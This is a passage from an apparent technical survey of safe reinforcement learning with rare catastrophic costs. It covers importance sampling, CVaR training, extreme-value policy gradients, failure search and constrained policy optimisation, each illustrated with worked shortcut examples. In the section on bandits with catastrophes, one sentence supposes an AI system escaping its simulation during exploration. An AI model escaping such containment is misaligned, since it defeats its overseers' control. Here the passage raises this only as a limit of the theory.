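| 50% | 0.002 | 1 | 100 | 50 |

Raising the simulated disaster rate also improves the policy update. In the earlier batch of 100 episodes, half of them shortcuts, the score is the reward minus twice the cost. The true gradient is −0.25, but plain sampling gives +0.25 about 95% of the time. At a simulated rate of 10%, the batch contains five disasters on average, and exactly five give an estimate of −0.25. Each additional disaster lowers the estimate by 0.11. The estimate has the wrong sign only when there are two disasters or fewer, which happens about 11% of the time.

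The weights depend on the true disaster rate, which the simulation cannot provide. If the real rate were 0.002 and the designer believed it was 0.001, the estimated average cost would converge to half its true value, however many episodes the agent ran. At a simulated rate of 100%, every trip would contribute exactly 0.001 × 1,000 = 1, so the variance would be zero, but the designer could calculate that product without running the simulation.

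Importance sampling is more useful when the agent can still act after the danger appears. For example, we may know how often strong gusts occur but not how to fly a helicopter through one, and the agent can practise flying through them thousands of times in a simulator.

Long episodes need more care, because an episode's weight is the product of the ratios for all its steps. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each with a 0.1% chance of a hazard, and the simulator raises that chance to 10% at every step. In reality about 90% of episodes contain no hazard. In the simulator only about one in 38,000 is free of hazards, and its weight is about 34,000. Most batches would then contain no information about ordinary behaviour. It is safer to change a few decisive settings, preferably once per episode.

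### Learning which settings to simulate

The designer may not know which settings are decisive. Ciosek and Whiteson's method, OFFER, learns them together with the policy. It draws the adjustable settings of the simulator, such as wind or friction, from a distribution with parameters ψ. After each episode it makes two updates:

1. It changes the policy by REINFORCE, or a version with a critic, using the importance weight.
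2. It changes ψ to reduce the variance of the gradient estimate in the first step.

This variance is smallest when each kind of episode appears in proportion to its true probability times the size of its contribution to the gradient. For the shortcut with a cost weight of 2, this product is 0.999 × 2 for uneventful trips and 0.001 × 1,998 for disasters. The two are equal, so the best simulated disaster rate is 50%. OFFER also gives each policy parameter its own step size, because parameters that matter only in disasters have much larger gradients than the rest.

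The main test was a modified version of mountain car, a standard task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. In 1% of episodes, the landscape was shifted sideways and all penalties were 1,000 times larger. An ordinary policy gradient improved in the normal episodes but hardly changed its average penalty, which depended almost entirely on the rare ones. OFFER learned to simulate the rare landscape about 80% of the time, or about 90% when the agent couldn't observe which landscape it was in, and its average penalty fell substantially. In a second task, where a robot arm had to avoid a wall that was usually far away but occasionally close, OFFER found a safe policy and the ordinary method did not.

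Frank and colleagues' earlier method requires the designer to know in advance which events are rare. OFFER does not, but the rare events do have to occur during training. An event with a probability of 1% turns up quickly. On the shortcut, the search for ψ would still start badly, because each update makes the episode just simulated more likely. Each uneventful trip would lower the simulated disaster rate slightly, until a first disaster raised it sharply. A designer who suspects the danger can avoid this by starting with a high simulated disaster rate. Ciosek and Whiteson's convergence proof allows that, because it holds for any simulated distribution that gives every outcome some probability.

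### Hard conditions and "blindness to success"

Training on CVaR has a further problem, which *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) calls blindness to success. A method that learns only from the worst 5% of episodes may never learn from a good strategy, because episodes that use it turn out well and so are left out.

One example is a maze with a short path and a long one. The agent gains 16 points for reaching the target and loses one point per step, up to a total of 32. In 20% of episodes, a guard on the short path takes an average of 32 points from the agent. The short path has the higher average score, but the long path scores higher in the worst 5% of episodes, and the agent should optimise its score in those episodes.

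The standard CVaR method of Tamar and colleagues failed to learn this. During training, the agent took the long path in up to half the episodes of a batch, but none of those episodes was among the worst 5%. In most batches, the agent reached neither the guard nor the target in any of the worst episodes, so they all scored −32. The method subtracts the VaR from each score, and the VaR was also −32, so the gradient was zero. Greenberg and colleagues prove that a zero gradient of this kind is likely to persist. If a quarter of episodes tie for the worst score and each update uses the worst 5% of 400 episodes, the chance of escaping within a million updates is below one in ten million.

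Their method, CeSoR, makes two changes. It delays risk aversion by training on all the episodes in a batch at first, then gradually narrowing to the worst 5% over the first 80% of the updates. It also samples hard conditions more often, using the cross-entropy method. After each batch, it refits the distribution of conditions, here the frequency of the guard and the size of the toll, to those in roughly the worst fifth of the episodes. Importance weights correct for the altered sampling. One episode in five still comes from the original distribution, which steadies the estimate of the VaR and reveals any change in which conditions are hard.

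In the maze, the agent learned the long path only when both changes were used. It still missed the long path when given only the hard conditions, and with only the delay it found the long path but preferred the short one.

CeSoR also did well in a driving task in which a car follows an erratic leader for 30 seconds. The leader brakes hard with probability 0.002 at each of 20 decisions, so this happens in about 4% of episodes. In the worst 1% of episodes, CeSoR's cost was 28% lower than the other methods'. The standard CVaR method did worse than a plain policy gradient, even when measured by CVaR.

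These hazards are much more frequent than disasters on the shortcut. A batch of 400 episodes with 200 shortcuts has an 82% chance of containing no disaster. The lowest scores then come from the safe route, which returns 1 instead of 2, so nothing would lead the sampler to simulate more disasters. Greenberg and colleagues also keep the weights between 1/5 and 5 for numerical stability, which could cause trouble here. If the simulated disaster rate did reach 10%, the proper weight of 0.01 would be raised to 0.2, and the estimated average cost of a shortcut would be 20 instead of 1. This error favors caution, but it is large enough to rule out the shortcut in cases where it is worth taking.

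The methods so far all require control over the training conditions and knowledge of how likely those conditions are in real use. A simulator usually provides that control, though Greenberg and colleagues note that a company can also control physical conditions, for example by choosing the hours at which its test cars drive.

### Extrapolating from milder accidents

Even with a simulator, it may be unclear which settings to change. Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, give the example of a large portfolio of complicated financial contracts, where nobody may know in advance which market movements would do the most damage. They estimate the tail of the cost distribution from the highest sampled costs, without changing how the samples are generated. Their method uses extreme value theory, which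 hydrologists use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

The first step is to choose a high threshold u and keep the amounts y by which costs exceed it. For a wide class of distributions, a theorem from the 1970s shows that as u rises, the distribution of these excesses approaches a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(excess ≤ y) = 1 − (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

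The scale σ says how large the excesses typically are. The shape ξ says how slowly the probability falls off for very large ones, with higher values meaning a heavier tail. If ξ is below 1, CVaR at level α follows from the two fitted numbers:

CVaR ≈ u + (σ/(1 − ξ)) × (1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ), where s = P(C > u)/(1 − α).

Davar and colleagues built this into an algorithm called POTPG, for "peaks over threshold policy gradient". Each update has four steps:

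1. The agent runs a batch of episodes and the program records their total costs.
2. A series of statistical tests picks the threshold from 20 candidates between the 79th and 98th percentiles.
3. The program fits σ and ξ to the excesses and calculates CVaR.
4. It changes each policy parameter slightly, reruns the simulation with the same random numbers and recalculates CVaR. The differences give the gradient.

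In a first test, the costs followed a generalised Pareto distribution exactly and the target was CVaR at level 0.998. With 2,000 episodes per batch, the ordinary estimate uses only the four worst episodes, while POTPG can use between 40 and 420. POTPG approached the best policy faster, especially when the tail was heavy.

The second test was more realistic. A bank that has sold a stock option can protect itself against large price movements by buying other options, but full protection is expensive. The policy had one parameter, the share of this exposure to cover. Davar and colleagues simulated a million price paths for each of several values and found that the best share was about 0.6 for CVaR at level 0.999. They then ran POTPG and the ordinary method 100 times each with 1,000 paths per batch, so the ordinary estimate depended on a single path. POTPG's errors were much smaller. The advantage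 shrank with 10,000 paths per batch, and neither method settled exactly on the best value.

POTPG needs one extra simulation per parameter, which is impractical for a neural network. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, October 2026), a successor to POTPG, avoids this by holding the threshold fixed and differentiating the CVaR formula through the simulated costs, which gives the whole gradient at once. If no threshold passes the tests, the program uses the ordinary CVaR estimate for that update.

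They trained a network with nearly 10,000 parameters to hedge an option on a stock that occasionally jumps in price. In ordinary markets, its average hedging error was −1.31 (a small gain), the same as that of a network trained on the ordinary estimate. On 3,000 paths from the most extreme 0.1% of market outcomes, its average error was 10.03, compared with 17.49 for the other network. The difference persisted when they varied the number of training paths from 50,000 to 400,000.

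Pérez Mendoza and Godin warn that this does not imply an equal reduction in overall risk. In an earlier comparison, the two kinds of network ended up with almost the same CVaR at level 0.999, the quantity they were trained to reduce. Part of the gain on extreme market paths may therefore be offset by worse results in other bad outcomes. Their approach also requires costs that change smoothly with the policy's parameters, which rules out an all-or-nothing choice between two routes.

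### A cost limit based on the tail

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same distribution to a cost limit. Their algorithm, EVO, requires that

average cost + margin ≤ d,

where the margin is a quantile of the amounts by which episodes exceed the average, according to a fitted generalised Pareto distribution. The sum estimates a high quantile of the total cost. If 60% of episodes cost less than the average, for instance, and the margin covers 75% of the excesses, then about 90% of episodes should stay within d.

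EVO also reuses stored experience, favouring samples with exceptionally high costs or exceptionally good results. It fits one tail distribution to costs and another to reward advantages, then replays each sample with a probability proportional to the sum of its quantile levels in the two.

One questionable step in the method is using the average as the threshold for the Pareto distribution. The theorem behind that distribution concerns high thresholds, and the average is usually not high. Gao and colleagues show that the Pareto distribution fit better than a normal distribution in their tasks, but they acknowledge that it can fit poorly when extreme costs are not much larger than ordinary ones.

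The other doubtful step is how EVO adjusts costs from earlier policies before it fits the tail. It multiplies each cost by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one. That is the right correction for an average, but a tail fit should leave the cost unchanged and use the ratio to weight it. If the agent is now half as likely to take the shortcut as it was when a disaster occurred, EVO's formula turns a cost of 1,000 into a cost of 500.

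The experiments covered robot navigation and speed-limit tasks, with six random seeds, ten million training steps and a cost limit of 25. EVO earned about as much reward as Constrained Policy Optimization and more than WCSAC and Sauté RL. Its cost quickly fell below the limit and stayed there, which Gao and colleagues describe as zero constraint violations. However, the curves show average cost, and the theoretical guarantee also concerns expected cost, so an agent that always took the shortcut, with an average cost of 1, would also have zero violations by this standard.

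### A disaster of a different kind

Extrapolation works when severe accidents are larger versions of mild ones. Market losses are often like this, but the shortcut is not. Before the first disaster all its costs are zero, so no cost exceeds any threshold and there is nothing to fit. Afterwards, all the excesses are the same size. POTPG estimates the shape from their mean Ȳ and variance S² as

ξ = ½ (1 − Ȳ²/S²),

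and this is undefined when the variance is zero.

A fit that looks good can be more dangerous. Suppose every trip by the shortcut also scratches the paint, at a cost that follows an exponential distribution with an average of 2. A thousand trips without a disaster would give an excellent fit, and the formula would put CVaR at level 0.999 at about 16, when the true value is about 1,000. The scratches and the disaster have different causes, so the scratches contain no information about the disaster, and a goodness-of-fit test on data without a disaster can't detect that.

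### Searching for failures

If testers can choose the conditions of each trial, they can look for failures directly. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) tested two trained agents this way, one controlling a simulated humanoid that had to stay upright and the other driving a simulated car. After fewer than 300,000 episodes of training, the humanoid typically fell only once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing on that scale could easily have missed the problem.

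A program that learns to predict failures needs examples of them, and a good agent rarely fails. Uesato and colleagues therefore used records from earlier in training, when the agent failed more often. They trained a network on these records to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions and the stage of training. To find a failure in the final agent, the program draws many starting conditions, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeats this until the agent fails.

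The same predictor can help estimate the failure rate faster. If f is the predicted chance of failure, the program accepts a randomly drawn starting condition with probability √f and weights the result by 1/√f. This keeps the estimate unbiased even if f is inaccurate, as long as f is never zero. The square root is the best choice because the outcome is partly random even when the starting conditions are fixed.

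| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure, guided search | 5 | 33 |
| Episodes to estimate the failure rate within a factor of 3, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Episodes to estimate the failure rate within a factor of 3, guided sampling | 750 | 15,000 |

The first two rows are medians over five agents, and the last two are for 95% confidence. The guided method helps less with estimating a failure rate than with finding one failure, because an estimate needs samples that cover all the ways the agent fails. The guided estimates were still useful. When Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid, 36 had no failures under random testing, so random testing could not rank them. The guided method picked one that was more than three times as reliable.

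They considered the cross-entropy method, which CeSoR later used, but rejected it because their agents either failed or didn't, with no moderately bad outcomes to guide the search towards the worst ones. They used records from weaker agents instead, which worked only because those agents failed in similar ways to the final agent. If the final agent has a new kind of failure, the predictor has no examples of it. A weaker agent would not help with the shortcut, because it would crash once in 1,000 trips, as any agent would. Unless the simulator exposes a cause, such as ice on the road, the predictor would give every trip the same risk.

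*"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) argues that the rarity of crashes is a separate problem from the complexity of traffic, because most driving data contain almost no information about crashes. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning to train the other vehicles in a simulation to create dangerous situations for the car under test. Importance weights kept the estimated crash rate unbiased, and the tests ran 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than in normal traffic.

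Training those other vehicles is itself a rare-event problem, since few of their manoeuvres lead to a crash. REINFORCE multiplies the term for every step by the episode's outcome, and the terms for the many steps that didn't influence the outcome add only noise. Dense reinforcement learning leaves those terms out. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) explains that the method keeps only the states from which a crash is possible according to learned predictions, joins them as if they were consecutive, and passes the crash signal back along the shortened chain. Michigan Engineering (2023) says that this makes testing much cheaper, because the car meets more dangerous events in less time. Dense reinforcement learning can't help with the shortcut, which has only one step.

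Developers use these searches to test a finished agent, but they can also add the failures they find to the training data. This is a form of adversarial training, which a later section discusses for language models.

### How good must the guess be?

A search always starts from some idea of where the failures are. *Online Learning 2*, a forum post, describes Jessica Taylor's *bandit learning with catastrophes*, a problem setting for studying how accurate that idea has to be. A learner tries several ways of acting, called arms, and sees how each performs on sampled situations. Catastrophes do no harm during this exploration phase, because they happen in a simulator or because human overseers only judge what would have happened. The learner then picks one arm to deploy, aiming for a high reward after subtracting a very large penalty for risk.

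Taylor's proposal gives the learner a guess about where the rare catastrophic situations are. The guess may be poor, but it must contain a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives every situation at least a fraction *a* of the probability that situation has among real catastrophes. The learner samples from both the normal situations and the guess, and it caps the penalty for risk. Taylor proves that an arm that is nearly optimal under the capped penalty is also nearly optimal under the original one. The number of samples needed then depends on *a*, however rare the catastrophes are.

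Suppose disasters on the shortcut happen only when there is ice, which is one day in 1,000. Someone who suspects ice, among other possible causes, might make 10% of the simulated days icy. This guess has a = 0.1, and the learner would have its first disaster after about ten trips instead of a thousand. The guess doesn't have to match how often ice occurs, but the learner needs to know the true frequency to weigh the risk against the reward.

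If the guess leaves out ice, a is zero and the guarantee no longer holds. According to the post, it may be very difficult to find a guess with a grain of truth for every arm and every situation. The result also assumes that at least one arm carries no risk and that exploration is harmless. An AI system that could escape its simulation during the exploration phase would violate the last assumption.

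### Learning from a few real failures

Without a simulator, an agent has to learn from real failures and should have as few of them as possible. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) train a critic to predict the probability that an action will eventually lead to failure. The only signal is whether a failure occurred, but the critic learns step by step, so each failure also raises the predicted risk of the states shortly before it. The agent can then learn to avoid near misses that nobody has labelled.

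The critic is trained to overestimate danger. Its training objective includes a term that raises the predicted risk of actions the current policy would take and lowers it for actions in the stored data. If an action's predicted risk is above a threshold, the agent draws another before acting, up to 100 times. If none is safe enough, it takes the one with the lowest predicted risk. The threshold becomes stricter as the recent failure rate approaches the limit. The policy update also uses the critic's predictions, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier.

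Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested this on five simulated robot tasks, including walking without falling and pushing a block without toppling it. Their agents failed up to 50% less often during training than agents trained with earlier methods, with similar or better task performance. Some failures remained even with a limit of zero, mostly early on, when the critic was still inaccurate. They point out that this is unavoidable, because an agent that learns about failure only by failing has to fail at least a few times.

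How much the critic overestimates the risk depends on how familiar the action is. If the policy takes the shortcut with probability p and the shortcut makes up a share p′ of the stored data, minimising the objective adds

κ (p/p′ − 1)

to the estimated risk, where κ is the weight on the extra term. With κ = 1, p = 0.5 and p′ = 0.25, the critic adds 1 to a true risk of 0.001, which is more than enough to stop the agent. This is a sensible brake on a policy that is moving towards an action faster than the evidence accumulates. But once the shortcut is as common in the data as in the policy, the addition is zero. If none of the stored trips ended in disaster, the critic then predicts no risk at all.

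## Choosing an update direction from separate reward and cost gradients

Lagrangian methods combine reward and cost into one score, with cost weighted by the multiplier λ, and follow the gradient of that score. An algorithm can instead compute separate gradients for reward and cost, then choose its step based on their directions and how far the policy is from the cost limit. If the gradients are accurate, this can increase reward while holding cost steady. When disasters are rare, the cost gradient estimated from a single batch is usually zero, and most of these methods then take the same step as an algorithm that ignores cost.

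### When the two gradients conflict

The reward gradient g_r points in the direction in parameter space that raises the average reward fastest, and the cost gradient g_c does the same for the average cost. A small step x changes the reward by about g_r · x and the cost by about g_c · x, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) say in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the gradients conflict when g_r · g_c is positive, because a step along g_r then raises both reward and cost. Some papers reverse the sign of the cost gradient so that it points towards lower cost, in which case the gradients conflict when the angle between them is more than 90°.

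The original shortcut has only one parameter, and both gradients equal p(1 − p), so every step that raises the reward raises the cost by the same amount. A second shortcut gives the agent more options. Suppose each episode has two legs, each with a safe route and a shortcut, and the agent picks both routes at the start. Both shortcuts have the usual 1 in 1,000 chance of a cost of 1,000. The first pays 1 more than its safe route and the second pays 3 more. If the agent takes each with probability 0.5, the average cost is 1, which we also take as the limit. The gradients are

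g_r = (0.25, 0.75) and g_c = (0.25, 0.25).

Their product is 0.25, so they conflict. Projection removes the part of the reward gradient that lies along the cost gradient:

g_r − (g_r · g_c / ‖g_c‖²) g_c = (0.25, 0.75) − 2 × (0.25, 0.25) = (−0.25, 0.25).

The projected step makes the first shortcut less likely and the second, higher-reward shortcut more likely. Adding the full reward gradient to the parameters would raise the average reward by 0.60 and the average cost by 0.24. Adding the projected gradient raises the average reward by 0.12 and leaves the average cost at 1. The cost stays exactly constant here because the example is symmetric. In general, it stays constant only to first order, meaning for very small steps. Repeated projected steps move the policy towards the best one within the cost limit, which always takes the second shortcut and never the first.

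A Lagrangian step with λ = 2 would be identical, since it also subtracts twice the cost gradient. The projection calculates this coefficient from the current gradients, whereas a Lagrangian method has to reach it through many small adjustments to λ.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, built a neural-network algorithm, CPO, that looks for the best step within the limit at every update. Ideally it would search nearby policies for the one with the highest reward and an acceptable cost, but measuring each candidate's cost would require new episodes. CPO therefore uses estimates that, as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) points out, need samples only from the current policy and have the correct value and slope there. The local problem is to

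maximise E[A] subject to J_c + E[A_c]/(1 − γ) ≤ d and average KL divergence ≤ δ.

A and A_c are the reward and cost advantages, averaged over states the old policy visits and actions the new one would take. J_c is the old policy's average cost, and γ is the discount factor. The KL divergence measures how much the action probabilities have changed. Policies within δ of the old one form the trust region, where the estimates should still be accurate.

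For small steps, CPO replaces the reward and cost with straight-line approximations and the KL divergence with a quadratic one. If x is the change in the parameters, c = J_c − d is the current excess cost and H is a matrix describing how quickly the KL divergence grows, the problem becomes

maximise g_r · x subject to c + g_c · x ≤ 0 and ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ.

Each update then has four steps:

1. The agent runs a batch of episodes, and the program estimates g_r, g_c, c and H.
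2. If some step in the trust region satisfies the approximate cost limit, the program calculates the best one. It has the direction H⁻¹(g_r − νg_c), where ν is a multiplier that CPO computes from scratch each time.
3. If no such step exists, the program takes a recovery step. This ignores reward and goes as far as the trust region allows in the direction −H⁻¹g_c, which lowers the cost fastest.
4. A line search checks the proposed step against the sampled estimates of cost and KL divergence. If it fails, the program shortens it and tries again.

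In the example with two shortcuts, a trust region of δ = 0.01 gives a step of (−0.2, 0.2). The probability of taking the first shortcut falls from 0.50 to 0.45, and the probability of taking the second rises to 0.55. One update in this trust region can lower the average cost by at most about 0.1. If the limit were 0.8 instead of 1, one update could not meet it, so CPO would take a recovery step and lower both probabilities to 0.45.

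The cost estimate can be wrong because a new policy visits different states from the old one. Achiam and colleagues prove that the resulting error is at most proportional to the average change in the action probabilities, which the trust region limits. After an exact solution of the local problem, the new cost is therefore at most

d + √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)²,

where ε is the size of the new policy's largest average cost advantage in any state. In their experiments δ was 0.01 and γ was 0.995, so the second term is about 5,600ε. Even with ε at only 0.01, the bound would permit an excess of 56, in tasks with limits between 0.1 and 10. The experiments are better evidence than the bound that CPO controls cost.

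In some tasks, simulated robots earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe area. In others, they collected apples and avoided bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit for most of training, while a Lagrangian method often overshot or overcorrected. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the Lagrangian method within the limit in the simplest tasks, but could greatly reduce its reward. Fixed penalties were also hard to tune. For a four-legged robot on the circle task, a penalty of 1 led to enormous costs, while a penalty of 5 stopped it from learning to earn any reward. The later comparison that Stooke and colleagues cite did not confirm CPO's advantage over Lagrangian methods.

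Achiam and colleagues also tightened the limit by adding to each step's cost the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon, usually within 5 or 20 steps. A small network learned to predict this probability during training. The addition made up for almost all of the remaining approximation error and spread the sparse cost over the steps leading up to each costly event.

### Projecting after the reward step

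*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) introduces PCPO, which splits each update into two steps. PCPO first takes the best reward step within the trust region, ignoring cost. If the resulting policy breaks the cost limit, PCPO moves to the nearest policy that satisfies an approximation of that limit. This is arguably simpler than solving CPO's joint problem, but it deals with cost only after the reward step.

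With the two shortcuts, PCPO's reward step is (0.09, 0.27), and the projection changes it to (−0.09, 0.09). The resulting step has the same direction as CPO's but is less than half as long, because PCPO uses most of the trust region on movement that the projection then cancels.

PCPO doesn't need a separate recovery step because there is always a nearest point that satisfies a linear limit, but the projection can move the policy outside the trust region. The OmniSafe software library's manual page, *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, gives a bound for a policy that starts over the limit. The bound has the same form as CPO's, but δ grows with the square of the current violation, so the guarantee weakens as the violation grows.

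### Switching between reward and cost

Xu, Liang and Lan (2020), in *CRPO*, do without a combined step. After estimating the average cost of the current policy, their algorithm follows a simple rule:

- If the estimate is at most d + η, take one step to raise the reward.
- Otherwise, take one step to lower the cost.

Any standard policy-gradient method can compute the steps. When there are several costs, the algorithm picks any one that is over its limit. The tolerance η is the only new setting. The rule responds immediately, whereas a Lagrange multiplier may take many updates to fall after the policy returns to the limit.

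Xu and colleagues prove that after T updates, both the excess cost and how far reward falls short of the best feasible policy's are at most proportional to 1/√T, apart from errors from the networks' limited size. The best earlier rate they cite for the excess cost of a Lagrangian method was slower, at 1/T^(1/4). Their result applies to a policy drawn at random from those that passed the cost check, and it requires critics accurate enough for that check to be reliable.

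CRPO was tested on balancing a pole on a cart and on swinging up a two-link arm, with two costs in each task and ten runs per method. It followed the limits almost exactly and met them sooner than the Lagrangian baseline, which tended to enforce them too strictly or too loosely. The results varied little with η, which was 0.5 in the main tests. That value would be too large for the original shortcut with a limit of 0.5. The threshold would be 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and an agent that always takes the shortcut has an average cost of exactly 1, so CRPO would never take a step to reduce the cost.

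### Combining conflicting gradients

Near the limit, CRPO can alternate between steps that partly undo each other. Gu, Sel and colleagues (2024), in *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a band around the limit in which the algorithm works on both goals at once. Above the band it only lowers cost, and below the band it only raises reward. Inside the band, it compares g_r with the reversed cost gradient s = −g_c:

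- If the angle between them is at most 90°, the update is their average.
- If it is larger, the algorithm first removes from each gradient the part that lies along the other, and then takes the average.

For the two shortcuts, s is (−0.25, −0.25). The projected gradients are (−0.25, 0.25) for reward and (−0.15, 0.05) for cost, and their average is (−0.20, 0.15). To first order, this step raises the reward and lowers the cost.

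Gu and colleagues argue that projecting always gives a combined gradient at least as long as plain averaging would when the two conflict. This is not true when they point in nearly opposite directions, because both projections then shrink towards zero. In the original shortcut example they are exactly opposite. With a limit of 0.5 and a band from 0.4 to 0.6, p would rise to about 0.4 and stay there, since both projections are zero inside the band. The agent would earn 1.4 instead of the 1.5 that the limit allows. (The paper's convergence result excludes the case of exactly opposite gradients.)

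In simulated walking and standing-up tasks, the method earned more reward than CRPO and had lower costs. For a hopping robot with a speed limit, it also earned more than PCPO and PPO-Lagrangian. On a four-legged robot, it earned similar reward to the other methods and stayed within the limit, while PPO-Lagrangian exceeded it. Gu and colleagues report these results as learning curves rather than a table of scores.

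They also note that the weights on the two gradients depend on the same noisy samples as the gradients, so the errors do not cancel when the algorithm averages over many batches. Earlier work they cite showed that such methods may therefore fail to converge to the best solution. They address this by training the critics long enough to make the noise small.

### Suppressing the reward where a critic predicts danger

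The methods so far choose one direction for the whole batch. In *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications*, Zhou, Booher and colleagues (2024) adjust the balance between reward and cost for each state and action. They object that a limit on average cost allows dangerous behaviour in states the agent seldom visits, and prefer to limit the expected future cost of every action the policy might take in every state it can reach.

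Their starting point was a rule applied in hindsight. If an episode runs into danger after a given step, train that step to lower the cost, and otherwise train it to raise the reward. Because this makes the gradient very noisy, they replaced the hindsight with a critic's predictions. With one cost, each action's log-probability gradient has the weight

e^(−κQ_c) Q_r − w Q_c²,

where Q_r and Q_c are the predicted future reward and cost of the action, and κ and w are settings. The exponential fades out the reward as the predicted danger rises. Cost appears squared because Q_c serves both as the cost and as a stand-in for the probability of danger. The formula amounts to a Lagrangian method with a different price for each action, w Q_c e^(κQ_c), on top of the overall fading.

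Zhou and colleagues combined this with Recovery RL, Thananjeyan and colleagues' method with a second, cautious policy. They tested it on a four-legged robot that had to avoid moving obstacles without collapsing, and on a driving simulator:

| Task and method | Reward | Collisions | Other violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot: fixed penalty | 1,134 | 69.7 | 0.39 (collapses) |
| Robot: Recovery RL | 1,280 | 6.5 | 0.42 |
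| Robot: with suppression, κ = 3 | 1,215 | 4.4 | 0.43 |
| Robot: with suppression, κ = 1 | 1,176 | 2.9 | 0.54 |
| Driving: fixed penalty | 159 | 0.55 | 63 (out of lane) |
| Driving: Recovery RL | 125 | 0.24 | 33 |
| Driving: with suppression | 83 | 0.08 | 13 |

Suppression reduced collisions in both tasks. In the driving task, it also reduced reward by a third compared with Recovery RL, a loss that Zhou and colleagues call small. The robot had fewer collisions at κ = 1 than at κ = 3, even though a higher κ suppresses reward more strongly. The researchers acknowledge that κ still needs tuning. Several of them worked at Nuro, a self-driving company. In simulations based on Nuro's driving data, a variant of the method improved the collision rate by 2% and harsh braking by 38% compared with Recovery RL alone. Nuro then ran it on real vehicles.

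Squaring Q_c can make the penalty for very unlikely disasters tiny. Suppose the critic correctly estimates that the shortcut ends in disaster once in 1,000 trips, and the designer records each disaster as a cost of 1. Then Q_c is 0.001, the reward is still weighted at 99.7% when κ = 3, and the penalty is only w/1,000,000. The agent would need a w of about a million to prefer the safe route, whereas an ordinary penalty of 1,000 per disaster is enough. If the designer records each disaster as a cost of 1,000 instead, Q_c is 1, the shortcut's reward term shrinks from 2 to 0.1, and the agent avoids the shortcut at any w. The agent's behaviour therefore depends heavily on the units of cost.

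### Steering towards the limit from both sides

Fan and colleagues, writing in August 2026, start from the opposite complaint, that many safe policies leave too much of the permitted cost unused. They prove that if every policy with the highest possible reward breaks the limit, the best policy within the limit has an average cost of exactly d. Otherwise, mixing in a little of a higher-reward policy would increase the reward without breaking the limit. Their method, Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient (BSPG), adds a second term to the projected reward gradient:

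update = [g_r − (g_r · g_c/‖g_c‖²) g_c] − η (J_c − d) g_c/‖g_c‖.

The first part of the update raises the reward while holding the cost constant. The second part lowers the cost when it is over the limit and raises it when it is under. With the two shortcuts and η = 1, a limit of 0.8 gives an update of (−0.39, 0.11), and a limit of 1.2 gives (−0.11, 0.39). These equal Lagrangian steps with λ = 2.57 and λ = 1.43, respectively.

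On the original shortcut, the first part is always zero and the second moves p straight to the limit of 0.5. With exact gradients and small steps, BSPG therefore avoids the endless circling of the basic Lagrangian method. But it would also move p to 0.5 if the shortcut gave a reward of 0.9 instead of 2. The agent would then take the shortcut half the time even though the safe route was safer and gave more reward. The theorem does not cover this case, because the policy with the highest reward already meets the limit, but the update rule does not check for it.

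Fan and colleagues prove that the cost converges to the limit from either side, given exact gradients and a cost gradient that never gets close to zero. The proof does not cover the PPO-based version they tested. On the one navigation task in the experiment, BSPG earned more reward than CRPO and ESPO, a gradient-manipulation method. BSPG also kept the cost close to the limit, while the other two kept it well below. They caution that one task doesn't establish a general ranking. They also count closeness to the limit as a success in itself, which makes sense only if the designer regards all harm up to the limit as acceptable.

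### Batches without a disaster

All the calculations for the two shortcuts used the true cost gradient. In a batch of 100 episodes, there is about a 90% chance that neither shortcut leads to disaster. Every cost is then zero, the estimated cost gradient is zero, and there is nothing to project against:

| Method | Step with true gradients | Step after a batch without a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | (−0.20, 0.20) | (0.09, 0.27) |
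| PCPO | (−0.09, 0.09) | (0.09, 0.27) |
| CRPO | (0.09, 0.27) | (0.09, 0.27) |
| Gradient manipulation | (−0.20, 0.15) | (0.25, 0.75) |
| BSPG | (−0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.75) |

The first three rows show steps scaled to a trust region of 0.01, and the last two show updates before multiplication by a step size. Every entry in the last column points along the plain reward gradient. (CRPO takes a reward step in both columns because a cost of exactly 1 is within its threshold.)

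A disaster in the batch gives a cost gradient, but often a misleading one. Suppose the agent took the first shortcut, which led to disaster, and the safe route on the second leg. REINFORCE multiplies the whole episode's gradient by the cost, so in the estimate, taking the second shortcut lowers cost. With batches of 100 episodes and an accurate reward gradient, the projected step raises the true cost by about 95% as much as the unprojected one, on average over all these cases.

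CPO's guarantee does not help because it applies only to exact quantities. Each episode in the original shortcut problem has only one decision, so a new policy cannot change which states the agent visits, and CPO's bound on the cost after an exact step is d. But when costs are estimated from batches of 100 episodes, each batch without a disaster produces a full reward step, which passes the line search because the measured cost is zero. With a limit of 0.5, ten such batches in a row would raise p from 0.5 to about 0.98. The chance that all ten contain no disaster is about 46%.

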